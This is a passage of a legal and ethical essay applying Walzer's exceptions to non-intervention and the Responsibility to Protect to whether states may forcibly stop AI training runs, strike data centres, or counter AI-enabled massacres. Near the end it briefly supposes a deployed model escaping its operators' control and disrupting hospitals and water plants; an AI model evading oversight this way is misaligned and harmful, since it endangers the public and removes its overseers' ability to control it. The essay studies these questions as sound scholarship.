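In a civil war within a single community, outsiders should normally stay out. Under the lawyers' version of this rule, as Walzer reports it, foreign states may assist an established government while it faces only internal dissension and rebellion. Once the insurgents control a substantial part of the territory and population, they gain equal standing with the government, and other states must be neutral. Montague Bernard, a contemporary of Mill at Oxford, argued that foreign help either fails in its aim because it doesn't change the outcome, or changes the outcome and leaves the country with a government it would not have chosen if left alone.

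When one power breaks this rule, others may break it too, to cancel the effect. In Walzer's view, when Britain, France and the United States stayed out of the Spanish Civil War, they let the Germans and Italians decide the outcome instead of the Spanish. Counter-intervention has a narrow purpose. Walzer compares the counter-intervening state to a policeman who, instead of breaking up a fight between two people, tries to keep anyone else from interfering and, if that proves impossible, gives proportionate help to the disadvantaged fighter. The state does not aim to punish the other intervening power, or even necessarily to restrain it. Its right to act does not depend on which side deserves to win, though Walzer allows that a state may have the right to intervene when using it would still be wrong.

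A government that justifies force as counter-intervention must show that there is a civil war and that another power intervened first. The side it supports must also be able to sustain its own struggle against its internal enemies, and the government's support must roughly match the other power's.

Walzer uses these requirements to judge the American war in Vietnam. He considers the more sophisticated defence of it, which admits that there was a civil war and holds that the United States first assisted a legitimate government and later responded to covert moves by North Vietnam. The 1954 Geneva agreement had divided the country temporarily, with elections due in 1956, but the southern government refused to hold them. Walzer asks whether that government could fight its own internal war, and gives little weight to its refusal or to the sixty or so states that recognised the South despite it.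 Even with American money, weapons and advice, the government could not control its own subjects, so he concludes that it had no local political base and survived only through foreign help. The North certainly took part in a campaign of subversion and guerrilla war, but the insurgents had deep roots in the countryside and needed Hanoi much less than the Saigon government needed Washington.

The American effort was also too large. A counter-intervening state should do roughly as much as the other outside powers have done, because, in Walzer's words, "the goal of counter-intervention is not to win the war". President Kennedy had similarly said that the Vietnamese themselves would have to win or lose and that Americans could only help. But the United States could not win a war on those terms, and it kept escalating in search of a level of conflict at which its technology would give it an advantage,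 until it was fighting an American war in someone else's country. In a later essay on Mill, Walzer (2007) recalls that almost every American political and military leader repeated that Vietnamese freedom depended on the Vietnamese, but that the opponents of the war took this claim most seriously.

### Supplying AI to one side of a civil war

A state might intervene in a foreign civil war by supplying AI instead of troops. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had used force by arming and training the contra rebels, and that funding them was unlawful intervention but not a use of force. Giving a rebel army a model that finds targets for its drones seems closer to arming and training it, while giving it access to a general-purpose assistant seems closer to funding it, if that counts as intervention at all. Aid to the established government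 is less suspect, at least until the rebels hold enough territory that other states must stay neutral.

Another state may then offset the aid. It could give the other side a comparable system, send equipment that jams the drones, or supply something different with about the same effect. Paradela-López and Jima-González take a stricter view: the second state may cancel the effects of the first intervention but may not actively support either side. That is hard to reconcile with Walzer's policeman, who helps the weaker fighter. On either view, the second state may not try to win.

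Matching the aid would be mostly guesswork. This is already difficult with conventional weapons. When Saudi Arabia intervened in Yemen in 2015, it justified a massive bombing campaign by citing Iran's support for the Houthi movement. Paradela-López and Jima-González object that nobody had determined the extent of Iran's involvement and that the Saudi response was clearly disproportionate to it. A later study of the same war, *The contradictions inherent in the concept of symmetry* (2023), describes the general dilemma. The longer a state waits, the harder it is to work out what the first intervention did, but if it acts quickly, it knows less and is less likely to match that intervention. Both problems are worse with AI. Analysts can try to count tanks, but a model contributes better or faster decisions, which they can't see from outside. A supplier can also send the weights over a network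 in secret, or improve the system every week.

Since matching is so hard, a government might prefer to bomb the supplier's data centres. Counter-intervention cannot justify this, because it aims only to restore something like the natural balance of a local fight, and a strike on the supplier starts another fight between two states. Mill wanted Britain to aid the Hungarians if Russia aided the Austrians, which did not require attacking Russia itself. Iran recently attacked data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and a legal analysis in Just Security finds that its bombardment undeniably began an international armed conflict with both countries. The analysis does not consider whether Iran had any right to attack.

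The damage would also bear little relation to the aid. A large data centre may serve millions of people who have nothing to do with the war, and it may be training a model that nobody has offered to either side. Its loss might not even help, because the model in use at the front has already been trained, and an army with its own copy of the weights can keep using it without the supplier.

This limit is harder to defend when the army has no copy. Suppose that a rebel force sends its drone footage to a data centre abroad and receives a list of targets in return. The data centre is then supporting the war continuously, and destroying it would end the aid that upset the balance. It might even be a lawful target in a war between the two outside powers. *Clouds of war*, published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that a data centre with both civilian and military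 uses may qualify if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. But this rule covers what states already at war may attack, and does not justify going to war.

The nearest historical parallel is the American bombing of North Vietnam, which was meant partly to cut off supplies to the southern insurgents. Walzer condemns the escalation that the bombing was part of. A state that only wants to restore the balance can jam the connection or destroy the receiving equipment in the country where the fighting is.

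If the supplier's involvement on the rebels' side grows into an attack on the government, that government may defend itself and call on allies. This is the ordinary right of self-defence, which does not depend on any exception for civil wars.

Matching aid may put a second military AI system into a war that already has one, which is an awkward result for anyone who fears the technology itself.

### Whether developing dominant AI is itself an intervention

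A bolder argument would not depend on a civil war. It would hold that a state building a dominant AI is already intervening in every other state's affairs, so sabotaging the project is merely a response. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the fear that might lead a government to think this. If only one country had AI systems better than people at most or all cognitive tasks, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could secure its preferred outcomes across all forms of power and keep that position indefinitely. Other governments might expect it to use this advantage to destroy them as independent states, which the paper calls "trampling", and might therefore attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

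The argument is weak in law. Corn and Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, consider whether China's AI research could itself be a prohibited intervention against the United States, and conclude that in most cases it is not. When they discuss American sabotage of Chinese data, they explain that whether an act is coercive depends on the outcome the saboteur intends.

A state can coerce another in two main ways. It can back a demand with a threat, or it can take away the other state's control of its own affairs, for example by changing the vote count in an election. An ordinary training run does neither. The state training the model makes no demand, and during the run every other government controls what it controlled before. Other governments may feel compelled to spend more on defence or on their own AI. But a country also has to respond when smoke drifts in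 from a neighbour, and it would be odd to say that the neighbour had unintentionally coerced it. It is hard to say whether American controls on chip exports to China are coercive, even though the United States designed them to hold back a Chinese industry. A state that only builds up its own industry is much harder to call coercive.

The rule also binds only states, and in the United States companies train the frontier models. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may see little difference between the two. Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A company's research doesn't become an act of its government because a rival sees it that way, though that belief may make war more likely.

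Corn and Jensen's phrase "in most cases" allows for exceptions. A state might announce that it will use its coming system to dictate its neighbours' foreign policy, which would be a demand backed by a threat. Or it might train its models by letting them interfere in foreign elections. In these examples, however, the wrong is the threat or the interference, and it would be the same wrong if the state used an older technology.

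Even a clear case of prohibited intervention would not give the victim state a right to use force. Corn and Jensen raise the question of intervention partly because a violation might allow the victim to use cyber operations as countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state uses to make a wrongdoer comply with the law. Countermeasures may not involve force, so at most they could cover sabotage too mild to count as a forcible halt. Corn and Jensen also accept that cyber operations against China's research might themselves be coercive intervention in some circumstances, depending among other things on the source of the data and its value at that stage of development. Destroying an entire training run would be a much clearer case of coercive intervention than the run itself, because it would take a decision about a country's own technology out of its government's hands.

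Walzer's exception for counter-intervention applies when a foreign power's armies have already crossed the border. Critics might call this too legalistic, because a government that waits for the interference to begin will be too late to resist it. Patell and Guest take this worry seriously. A state that is about to become overwhelmingly powerful can promise not to abuse its position, but others have reason to doubt the promise, because the gains from breaking it could exceed any penalty and because leaders and their aims change. Patell and Guest also note that a rival may not be certain whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, or whether it would want to dominate others if it did. A government that attacks despite these doubts is acting against something that may happen later, and has to defend the attack as prevention.

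Stretching the counter-intervention exception to cover dominance would do little to support a halt. If dominance counted as an intervention, the matching response would be to build an equally capable AI. Patell and Guest mention a deliberate balance of capabilities as one way to reduce the danger of war, but people who want training stopped because the resulting AI might kill everyone would see a second project as adding to the danger.

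### The facts that would bring a halt within either exception

A government could still make a case on unusual facts. To rely on secession, it would have to show that the state fighting the rebels was training a model to use against them, that the model would be ready in time to affect the outcome, and that the rebels wanted the run stopped. To rely on counter-intervention, it would have to show that an outside power had moved its computers into the divided country and was training models there for the side it supported. Disabling those computers would remove roughly what the outside power had added, without touching that power's home territory.

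An installation of this kind is unlikely to be a frontier one, because few developers would put billions of dollars' worth of chips within range of artillery. An army near the front is more likely to run an existing model, perhaps after brief further training on local data. So the exceptions could cover some deployment, where one side is using a model in the war, but they would cover a frontier training run only if it were part of such a war. Neither exception would let a state pursue copies of the model into countries that had stayed out of the war.

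The permission would also end with the war, so a halt on these grounds would give someone who fears extinction from AI only a delay. Once the seceding people had its independence, or the outside powers had withdrawn, neither exception would justify stopping the developer from restarting the run, however dangerous the finished model might be.

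## Massacre and enslavement as grounds for a halt

Walzer's third exception allows intervention to rescue people from massacre or enslavement. People who fear that AI could kill on a vast scale may find it more promising than the first two, because its purpose is to save lives. It does not require that the victims form a separate nation or that another power has already intervened, and it allows the rescuers to fight to win.

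### Why massacre ends the presumption of fit

Mill's argument for self-help concerns the freedom of a community as a whole. Walzer thinks it has no force when the survival or minimal liberty of a substantial number of the community's members is at stake, because they may get no help unless it comes from outside. He thinks foreigners should usually presume that a government fits its community. Once a government turns savagely on its own people, however, they should assume either that it does not fit the community or that there is no longer a single community.

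McMahan (1996), in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*, describes how a state can act for one group of its citizens while systematically subordinating another. Such a state belongs to the first group, and its independence does not make the second group self-determining. A minority whose government is killing it therefore loses no self-government when foreigners stop the killing. Nardin, in *From Right to Intervene to Duty to Protect*, reads Walzer's exception as an extension of the rule against aggression. The victims are under attack from their own government, so a state that defends them acts like an ally defending an invaded country.

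Ordinary repression, such as censorship or the jailing of opponents, leaves the presumption in place. In his 1980 reply to critics, Walzer points out that most states in history have been oppressive by democratic standards, but that their own people have not usually judged them by those standards. But the victims of murder, slavery and mass expulsion can always be expected to condemn these acts. He added expulsion to the list in that reply. Walzer answers the objection that abuses lie on a continuum by saying that there is a chasm, with "nastiness on one side and genocide on the other".

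Walzer's test is whether the acts "shock the moral conscience of mankind". He means the convictions of ordinary men and women, since political leaders may have to suppress their indignation.

### Cuba and Bangladesh

Walzer looked for a purely humanitarian intervention and found none. States do not seem to send soldiers abroad only to save foreigners, so he asks what else the intervening government wanted and whether those aims interfered with the rescue.

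In the 1890s Spain was fighting insurgents in Cuba who lived off the land and apparently had wide support among the peasants. General Weyler ordered everyone in the countryside to move within eight days into towns his troops held, and declared that he would treat anyone who stayed outside as a rebel. The Spaniards neglected the health of the people they moved so badly that thousands died. The deaths caused an outcry in the United States and helped bring the country into war with Spain in 1898. But Americans had also invested in Cuban sugar, and expansionists cared about the sea approaches to a future canal across Panama.

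The insurgents asked the United States to recognise their provisional government, supply their army and blockade the coast. President McKinley instead invaded without recognising them. American troops occupied the island for three years, and the United States then granted it only drastically limited independence. Walzer thinks one might call this benevolent imperialism, but not humanitarian intervention. The people Spain had moved could go home after the American victory, but they could also have done so if the Americans had helped Spain crush the revolt. He argues that a rescuer need not adopt the purposes of the people it rescues, but must enter into them to some degree and may not stand in their way.

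India's invasion of East Pakistan in 1971 is his better example. That March, the Pakistani government responded to a movement for autonomy in the province by setting its army on the Bengalis there. Officers carried lists of political, cultural and intellectual leaders to kill. They also hunted down students and activists, and soldiers burned, raped and murdered far more widely. Millions of Bengalis fled to India, which sheltered and helped Bengali guerrillas during months of diplomacy. In December, the Indian army defeated the Pakistanis in a two-week war, and it soon left the new state of Bangladesh to govern itself.

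India also had strategic reasons to invade, because the war weakened an old enemy. Walzer still counts the invasion as humanitarian, since all of India's motives led it to do what the Bengalis were asking for. He also does not require that the guerrillas could have won without help, because people facing a massacre need rescue when they cannot stop it themselves.

Nardin would disregard motives and count an intervention as humanitarian if it aims to stop the killing, even if the government acted out of self-interest. Scheid, in *Introduction to armed humanitarian intervention*, is stricter and requires that the main immediate goal be humanitarian. On either view, a state could gain an advantage over a rival in AI by stopping an atrocity. But if it destroyed the rival's chips and left the killers free to continue, it would fail Walzer's test.

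In Bangladesh, the killing was under way, outsiders knew who the victims were and which army was responsible, and defeating that army would end the killing. In *The politics of rescue* (1995), Walzer admits that he had relied too much on cases like this, where a rescuer can remove a tyrant or a foreign army and go home. Where hatred is widespread, or where the same armed groups are both victims and killers, the massacres may resume as soon as the troops leave.

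### An AI system that carries out a massacre

Suppose a government decides to destroy an ethnic minority. It gives a model access to phone records, school registers and camera footage. The model identifies members of the minority, predicts where each will be that evening, and sends the locations to militias and armed drones. The Pakistani officers used paper lists for a similar purpose.

This case has every part of the structure. The government is no less guilty for using a model to pick out the victims, because it chose the aim and can call off the killing. Walzer holds that any state that can stop such a slaughter has at least a right to try.

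That right is a right to stop the massacre, which may or may not require disabling the AI. If the drones depend on the model to find people, and few soldiers are willing to do the killing themselves, disabling the model could end the massacre or give people time to escape. Scheid lists destroying chemical and biological weapons as a possible form of humanitarian intervention, and a model that directs the killing is a weapon in much the same sense. But if the militias already have their lists, destroying the computers would save few people. In Rwanda in 1994, killers without AI murdered nearly a million people in three months, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention*.

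A rescuer may have to do much more than halt an AI system. Bombing one data centre and withdrawing would hardly be a rescue if militias kept killing. Walzer thinks that people who begin a massacre lose their right to take part in their country's politics, including its ordinary violence, and that outsiders must defeat them. In his 2006 preface he writes that a state that had intervened in Rwanda would have had to overthrow the government and accept some responsibility for creating a new one.

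The computers might also be abroad. If the murderous government rents them from a foreign company, that company's own government may not know what they are being used for. Once it knows, it can order the company to end the service, which would stop the model without force. If it refuses, it is knowingly helping the killers. The encyclopedia describes governments as complicit when they give arms or logistical support to militias that attack their own people, and one could argue that a foreign supplier is complicit in the same way. Even then, a rescuer would have grounds only for cutting off the killers, and other customers might be using most of the data centre.

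A training run falls within this exception only if it is part of the atrocity. For instance, the government might be training a better model to find victims in hiding. While the killing continued, a rescuer could attack that run as it could attack an arms factory. The same permission would cover even a small run on a few dozen chips, but not a far more powerful model that the government was training for its tax office.

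### Surveillance that amounts to enslavement

Walzer means slavery literally. His critic Gerald Doppelt had taken the word to cover forced resettlement of the kind Spain practised in Cuba, and Walzer replied that the dictionary definition was sufficient. He gave no examples because he knew of no state that had ever intervened to free slaves, or even used slavery as a pretext for intervening.

By this definition, most AI surveillance is not enslavement. A government that scans every face and reads every message may frighten people out of politics, but they can still choose their work, keep their wages and move house. This is severe but ordinary oppression, and more efficient technology does not make it slavery. Walzer notes that people often stretch the word, as in the Marxist phrase "wage slavery". He wants a strict definition so that foreign armies stay out of other countries' politics.

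The definition does fit people if a government forces them to work and uses AI to stop them from leaving. For example, the inhabitants of a region might have to report to assigned factories. A model could track each of them by camera and phone, stop the food payments of anyone who misses a shift, and alert the police when someone approaches the boundary. The law might still call these people free citizens. Walzer considered a similar claim by activists that black South Africans under apartheid were slaves in effect. If that was accurate, he thought, they had the same moral status as legal slaves, and foreigners could intervene for either group.

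This exception could help a people who cannot show by fighting that they are a nation, because automated policing has silenced them. It would apply even if they did not fight, but their silence alone would not justify a halt. Outsiders would need evidence of forced labour and confinement, perhaps from people who had escaped or from the government's own orders.

Disabling the model might do little for the enslaved people. It could leave the boundary open for a night, but the guards would remain, and slavery lasted for centuries without computers. Freeing everyone might require defeating the government's forces and staying for years. The victims might also prefer a different kind of help. By Walzer's account, the activists who spoke of near-slavery in South Africa called for measures such as an economic boycott rather than an invasion. A rescuer who has to respect the purposes of the people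 it rescues can't ignore such a preference.

### A training run that may kill people everywhere

Suppose a company is training a model that many experts think has a one in ten chance of eventually killing everyone. The company's government has licensed the run, and neither wants anybody to die. The risk falls on the whole world, including the developers and their families, and there are no identifiable victims. There is also no perpetrator in the usual sense, and during the run the computers only adjust the model's parameters.

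Walzer's later statements of the exception are narrower than his early summary, which permitted the rescue of peoples "threatened with massacre" and might seem to cover future killing. In *Arguing About War*, Walzer (2004) says that only massacre, ethnic cleansing or mass enslavement "in progress" justifies marching an army into another country. The 2006 preface adds that a regime capable of mass murder but not engaged in it is not liable to attack. Scheid's definition is somewhat wider because it includes imminent atrocities, but the mass killing in this case might be years away or never happen.

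A passage in *The politics of rescue* offers more support for stopping the run. Walzer discusses keeping foreign troops in a country for a long time to prevent a massacre, which he calls "rescue-in-advance". The lives saved would be "speculative and statistical", since nobody could be sure that the disaster would have happened. He finds such arrangements hard to recommend but thinks that morally serious people must reconsider them. The lives saved by a forcible halt would be speculative in the same way. But no AI system has ever killed a population, whereas Walzer was thinking of places like Rwanda and Bosnia, where people could judge the danger from recent mass killing.

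The intervening state would also be protecting itself, which makes this case unlike Bangladesh. The encyclopedia describes humanitarian intervention as the rescue of people who are not the intervener's nationals, and quotes the phrase "saving strangers". Scheid notes that even rescuing a state's own citizens abroad traditionally counts as self-defence. (Walzer uses "humanitarian intervention" more loosely and applies it to Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe airport in Uganda, which rescued hostages.) If the model might kill everyone, a strike on the data centre would protect the attacker's entire population along with everyone else's. The attacker would be claiming to defend itself and others, and McMahan places such defence outside the category of intervention.

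Self-interest does not discredit the claim, any more than it discredited India's, but the attacker now has to prove something different. McMahan's point is about thwarting one state's aggression against another, and a state that licenses a risky experiment has attacked nobody. It may be exposing everyone to a terrible risk, and whether that makes it liable to attack depends on its responsibility for the risk. If the experiment is not aggression, a strike on it is an intervention after all, because the strike uses force to change another state's practices.

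Nardin bases both self-defence and rescue on defending people's rights against someone who violates them by force, so a government gains little by switching from one claim to the other, because it still has to identify an attack. At an event recorded in the Carnegie Council's *The New Killing Fields* (2002), Walzer and the journalist Peter Maass similarly argued that humanitarian intervention has the moral urgency of self-defence, and ranked it ahead of preventive war.

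If the danger is real, the strike would also save the people of the country it hit, but Walzer would ask what those people want. Many of them may think the model is safe and hope that it will cure diseases or make them richer. Foreigners who bombed the data centre would be acting on their behalf but against their ends, which is Walzer's complaint about the Americans in Cuba. Even if nearly everyone wants to survive, and people support the run only because they expect to survive it, the foreigners would still be overruling their judgement about a disputed risk. The Bengalis' rescuers did not have to do this, because the Bengalis already knew that the army was killing them.

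### Critics who would protect states less

Walzer answered four critics in 1980: Luban, Beitz, Doppelt and Richard Wasserstrom. Luban's *Just War and Human Rights* denies that all states have a duty not to intervene in one another's affairs. Wasserstrom asked how an attack aimed narrowly at a government that already denies people their rights could deprive them of anything more.

Walzer answered that foreign rescue would stop a people from deciding for themselves whether and when to rebel, and he gave Nicaragua as his example. In September 1978 the Sandinista rebels were losing to the Somoza government, and Luban believed that foreigners should have rescued them. Over the following months the rebels regrouped and won wider support, partly by committing themselves to the kind of regime they would establish. They overthrew Somoza in the summer of 1979. A foreign rescue would have cut this bargaining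 short, and the foreigners would have shaped the new government together with whichever faction they favoured. This is a good reason to let revolutions take their time, but not to tolerate a training run that might kill everyone, since there would be no survivors to regroup.

Beitz's objection is the most relevant to AI. He argued that states in an interdependent world are not relatively self-enclosed arenas of politics. Walzer replied that a country's fate still depends above all on its own politics, and cited Yugoslavia, Cuba and Iran. A dangerous AI system would be an exception, since nothing Kenyans decided at home could protect them from a lethal model trained in Texas. Kenya would have a stake in that training run, but a stake may entitle a country to information or a voice long before it entitles anyone to attack. Walzer was not sure that Beitz meant to defend military intervention,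 because Beitz's book had set it aside and discussed only nonviolent interference.

Hudson, a later critic, also finds Walzer's threshold too restrictive and proposes a wider "Atrocity Standard" in *Justice, Intervention and Force in International Relations*. In the chapter *Other jus ad bellum categories*, Hudson accepts that this standard alone might permit too many wars, and relies on the other tests of a just war to restrain it. Hudson also warns that when two sides escalate out of mutual fear, outsiders often can't tell which is the aggressor. That could easily happen with AI if two governments each licensed a hazardous run because they feared the other's. The word "atrocity" also suggests cruelty, and a government that takes a reckless gamble is not obviously cruel.

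Some broader standards do not require that a government intend abuse. The encyclopedia describes a range of culpability, from governments that do the killing themselves to those that are negligent or have lost control of their territory. *The Liberal Case for Humanitarian Intervention* (Tesón 2001) would also allow intervention where social order has collapsed, since there may then be no government capable of intending anything. A government that licensed a dangerous training run could count as negligent. Another approach drops culpability, and its only test is whether something threatens people's security, whatever the source. The encyclopedia's objection is that almost any widespread suffering would then qualify. Foreign virus laboratories and coal-fired power stations would also become possible targets.

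Nardin's discussion of famine suggests a narrower answer. Outsiders may use force against a warlord who starves people deliberately. But famine is more often the unintended and even unrecognised result of common practices, and in those cases usually nobody is straightforwardly liable. A training run that goes wrong would resemble the second kind of famine, except that the developers may have had plenty of warning.

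The broader standards would make the most difference if an AI system were already causing deaths that nobody intended, as a famine or a failed state can. Suppose a deployed model escapes its operators' control and disrupts hospitals and water plants in its own country. Thousands of people die, but the government hopes to regain control and refuses to shut the system down or accept foreign help. A strict reading of Walzer's exception might require outsiders to wait because nobody meant to kill anyone, although *The politics of rescue* includes victims of "easily preventable" famine among those who need help. If negligence is enough to justify intervention, outsiders could act to stop the deployed system. They would also have a much better reason to halt a training run for its successor than to halt a run whose models had never hurt anyone.

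## The responsibility to protect and its thresholds

In 2001 an international commission proposed that outsiders might use force to save lives even where nobody had meant to kill anyone. When governments endorsed the responsibility to protect in 2005, they limited it to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. A state that wanted to halt a dangerous training run could make some use of the 2001 wording, but under the 2005 wording it would first have to connect the run with one of those four crimes.

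### The commission's thresholds

The UN Security Council failed to act against the Rwandan genocide in 1994, and in 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's approval. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, asked how states should respond to another Rwanda if humanitarian intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. In response, Canada set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS), a twelve-member body led by Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and the Algerian diplomat Mohamed Sahnoun. *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), the commission's report, focuses on who is responsible for protecting people rather than on whether outsiders have a right to intervene. Under the report's principles, each state is first responsible for protecting its own people, and other states take over that responsibility if it is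 unwilling or unable to do so.

The commissioners would allow military action only in response to serious and irreparable harm to people that was happening or imminently likely. Large-scale ethnic cleansing would qualify, as would large-scale loss of life, "actual or apprehended, with genocidal intent or not", if it resulted from deliberate state action, state neglect or inability to act, or a state's collapse. They put no number on "large scale". They thought it made no basic moral difference whether a government or someone else was endangering people, and they treated abuses the same whether or not the effects reached other countries.

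The commissioners allowed force before any killing had begun if there was "clear evidence of likely large scale killing". Otherwise, they reasoned, other states would have to wait for a genocide to start before they could stop it. They also allowed force in overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes that kill or threaten many people, if the government cannot or will not cope or call for help. A flood, for example, has no perpetrator, so the government's only fault is leaving people to die.

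Some grave wrongs fell short of the threshold for military force. The commissioners recommended sanctions instead against systematic racial discrimination, the jailing of political opponents and the overthrow of elected governments. They left the rescue of a state's own citizens abroad to the law of self-defence. They also set precautionary tests, such as last resort and reasonable prospects of success, and thought these would probably rule out attacking any permanent member of the Security Council.

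### What governments agreed in 2005

At the 2005 UN World Summit, heads of state and government included R2P in paragraphs 138 and 139 of their final declaration. They accepted that each state must protect its populations from the four crimes and prevent the crimes and incitement to them, and that other states should help. They also said they were prepared to take collective action through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means were inadequate and national authorities were "manifestly failing" to protect their populations from these crimes. Such action can include force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

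According to a New Lines Institute essay on the doctrine's origins, the list of crimes appears five times in the two paragraphs. Governments had dropped anticipated loss of life, neglect and natural catastrophe from the threshold, and had also removed the commission's warning that states might act on their own if the Council did nothing. Many developing countries feared that powerful states would use humanitarian language as a pretext, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq had deepened their distrust.

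The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* describes the two paragraphs as a political commitment that rests on states' existing legal duties. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's 2009 report, *Implementing the responsibility to protect*, divides the doctrine into three pillars. Under pillar one, each state protects its populations from the four crimes, "whether nationals or not". Under pillar two, other states help it to do so. Under pillar three, states respond together, promptly and decisively, when a government is manifestly failing to protect its populations. They may respond with mediation or sanctions, but only the Security Council can authorise force. States may turn to any of the pillars at any point.

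Ban added that R2P does not change states' duty to refrain from using force except as the Charter allows. A government that bombed a foreign data centre on its own initiative therefore could not rely on the 2005 version of R2P, even if it had proof that someone was using the site to commit an atrocity.

### A reckless training run under the two texts

Take again the licensed training run that many experts think has a one in ten chance of eventually killing everyone, though nobody intends it.

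| Element | 2001 report | 2005 text | The training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Large-scale loss of life, or ethnic cleansing | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing, crimes against humanity | Mass death is the kind of harm the commissioners meant, but an accident is none of the four crimes |
| Intent | Unnecessary where many people may die | Required in some form for each crime | Nobody intends any deaths, so the run meets only the 2001 test |
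| Timing | Harm under way or imminently likely, with clear evidence if the killing has not begun | Authorities already "manifestly failing" | Doubtful in 2001 terms, because the deaths may be years away or never happen; not met in 2005 terms |
| Whose population | People at risk in another state, whether or not the effects cross its borders | The state's own populations, including resident foreigners | Met under both, since the danger extends to everyone |
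| The state's failure | Deliberate action, neglect, inability or collapse | Manifest failure to protect people from the four crimes | A careless licence might be neglect, but not a failure of the 2005 kind |

The 2001 wording comes close because the commissioners gave much more weight to how many people might die than to why. The word "apprehended" seems to cover deaths that are only feared. But the commissioners also required clear evidence that large-scale killing was likely, and a one in ten chance is not "likely" in the ordinary sense. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares could say the run meets this test. Someone who accepts the 10% figure would have to argue that a smaller chance is enough when the loss would be total, and the commissioners did not consider that argument. They were thinking of massacres, which have a large but limited number of possible victims.

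It is also unclear whether the government has been neglectful. The charge is fair if it ignored warnings from its own regulator. But if it had outsiders test the model, studied the results and judged the risk acceptable, "neglect" does not describe its decision well, even if critics think the decision was terrible.

Evidence would be another difficulty. The commissioners wanted a report from a universally respected and impartial source, but the obvious candidate, the International Committee of the Red Cross, was unwilling to provide one. They settled for reports by UN agencies and independent fact-finding missions. A mission can interview refugees and look for graves, but to judge a training run it would need access to the developer's models and test results, and its members might still disagree about what a more capable successor would do.

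International law defines the crimes in the 2005 wording too narrowly to cover the training run. Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, war crimes require an armed conflict, and crimes against humanity require a widespread or systematic attack directed against a civilian population. Ethnic cleansing is not a separate crime in law, though it usually involves one of the others. The Statute also generally requires that offenders mean to cause a result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. A developer who accepts a one in ten chance of disaster knows only that it may follow. The case would be different for developers who wanted their system to kill people, and for a government that knowingly sheltered them.

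States could change this by redefining the crimes, without amending paragraphs 138 and 139. Scher and colleagues suggest extending crimes against humanity to cover the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence, which would have that effect if governments adopted it. The treaty on crimes against humanity that governments are negotiating would be an obvious place to try. But governments would have to agree that pursuing superintelligence is criminal, and if they agreed on that, they could simply ban it.

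When a government uses AI to commit one of the four crimes, R2P applies as it would with any other weapon. It covers a government that uses a model to find members of a minority and send killers to them, or one that uses cameras and phone records to keep people at forced labour. The 2005 list is in one respect broader than both Walzer's exception and the commission's threshold, because crimes against humanity include persecution and unlawful imprisonment when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A government that used AI to select hundreds of thousands of people for detention camps might therefore trigger R2P without killing or enslaving any of them. The Security Council could then authorise outsiders to disable the system that chose the detainees, but it would have no reason under R2P to stop an unrelated training run in the same country.

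### What hosting AI developers might require

Most of what states promised in 2005 does not involve force. Under pillar one, a state that hosts AI developers must not let its own agencies use the developers' models to plan or incite atrocities against people on its territory. It could reasonably also require companies to watch for such uses by their customers. Other law already covers some victims abroad. In a 2007 judgment on Bosnia and Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that a state must do what it reasonably can to prevent a genocide elsewhere once it learns of a serious risk. If a militia committing genocide rents its target-finding software from a foreign data centre, the state hosting the data centre should make the provider cut off the service.

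None of this obliges a government to stop a company from taking reckless risks with its own model. States did not promise licensing or outside testing as part of R2P, though both may be wise. These measures would follow more naturally from the 2001 report, whose chairs wrote that states must protect their citizens from "avoidable catastrophe". A government that took this seriously would want to know what a model could do before it let anyone train a more powerful one.

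Pillar two could help countries that have large data centres but few specialists. Other governments could lend them people to test models, or warn them when a customer seems to be preparing an atrocity. The 2009 United Nations report also included a role for private companies. Ban cautioned that a pattern of false alarms or selective reporting could damage the UN's credibility. Governments would have good reason to distrust warnings about an AI project based on information from a rival developer or its intelligence services.

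Pillar three also includes peaceful measures. Ban's example was Kenya, where mediation and other outside efforts helped prevent further bloodshed after the disputed election of late 2007. If two governments were licensing hazardous runs because each feared the other's, a mediator who got both to pause would accomplish more than a strike on either, and would not need a finding that anyone had committed a crime.

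Cunliffe (2010), in *Dangerous duties*, criticises R2P as an imperfect duty, meaning one that no particular state is obliged to fulfil, and concludes that powerful states will decide when it applies. The states best able to help others supervise AI developers are mostly those whose own companies are advancing rapidly. Cunliffe also objects that R2P makes governments responsible for their people but less accountable to them, because outsiders judge their conduct. That objection is weaker when a training run endangers the whole world, because voters in the developer's country can't consent to the risk on behalf of foreigners.

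### Cyclone Nargis and the attempt to widen the list

Governments had an early chance to apply R2P to a natural disaster when Cyclone Nargis devastated Myanmar's Irrawaddy Delta on 2 and 3 May 2008. *The responsibility to protect the survivors of natural disaster* (Barber, 2009) gives estimates of 130,000 people dead or missing and 2.4 million affected. For weeks the ruling generals severely restricted foreign aid. Within days of the storm, Bernard Kouchner, the French foreign minister and a co-founder of Médecins Sans Frontières, proposed that the Security Council invoke R2P and impose aid deliveries on the government. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Burma/Myanmar*, advocates of coercion were considering air drops and landings from ships offshore.

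Kouchner would have had a strong case under the 2001 wording, because the cyclone was an overwhelming natural catastrophe and the government was obstructing relief, but he had almost none under the 2005 wording. *"Responsibility to Protect" Does Not Apply to Myanmar* (Lee, 2008) reported that Edward Luck, the UN's special adviser on R2P, said the doctrine did not apply. China said the cyclone was a natural disaster and not the Council's business, while Indonesia preferred other forums. Even Britain and the United States were sensitive to the need for the generals' consent, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 4*.

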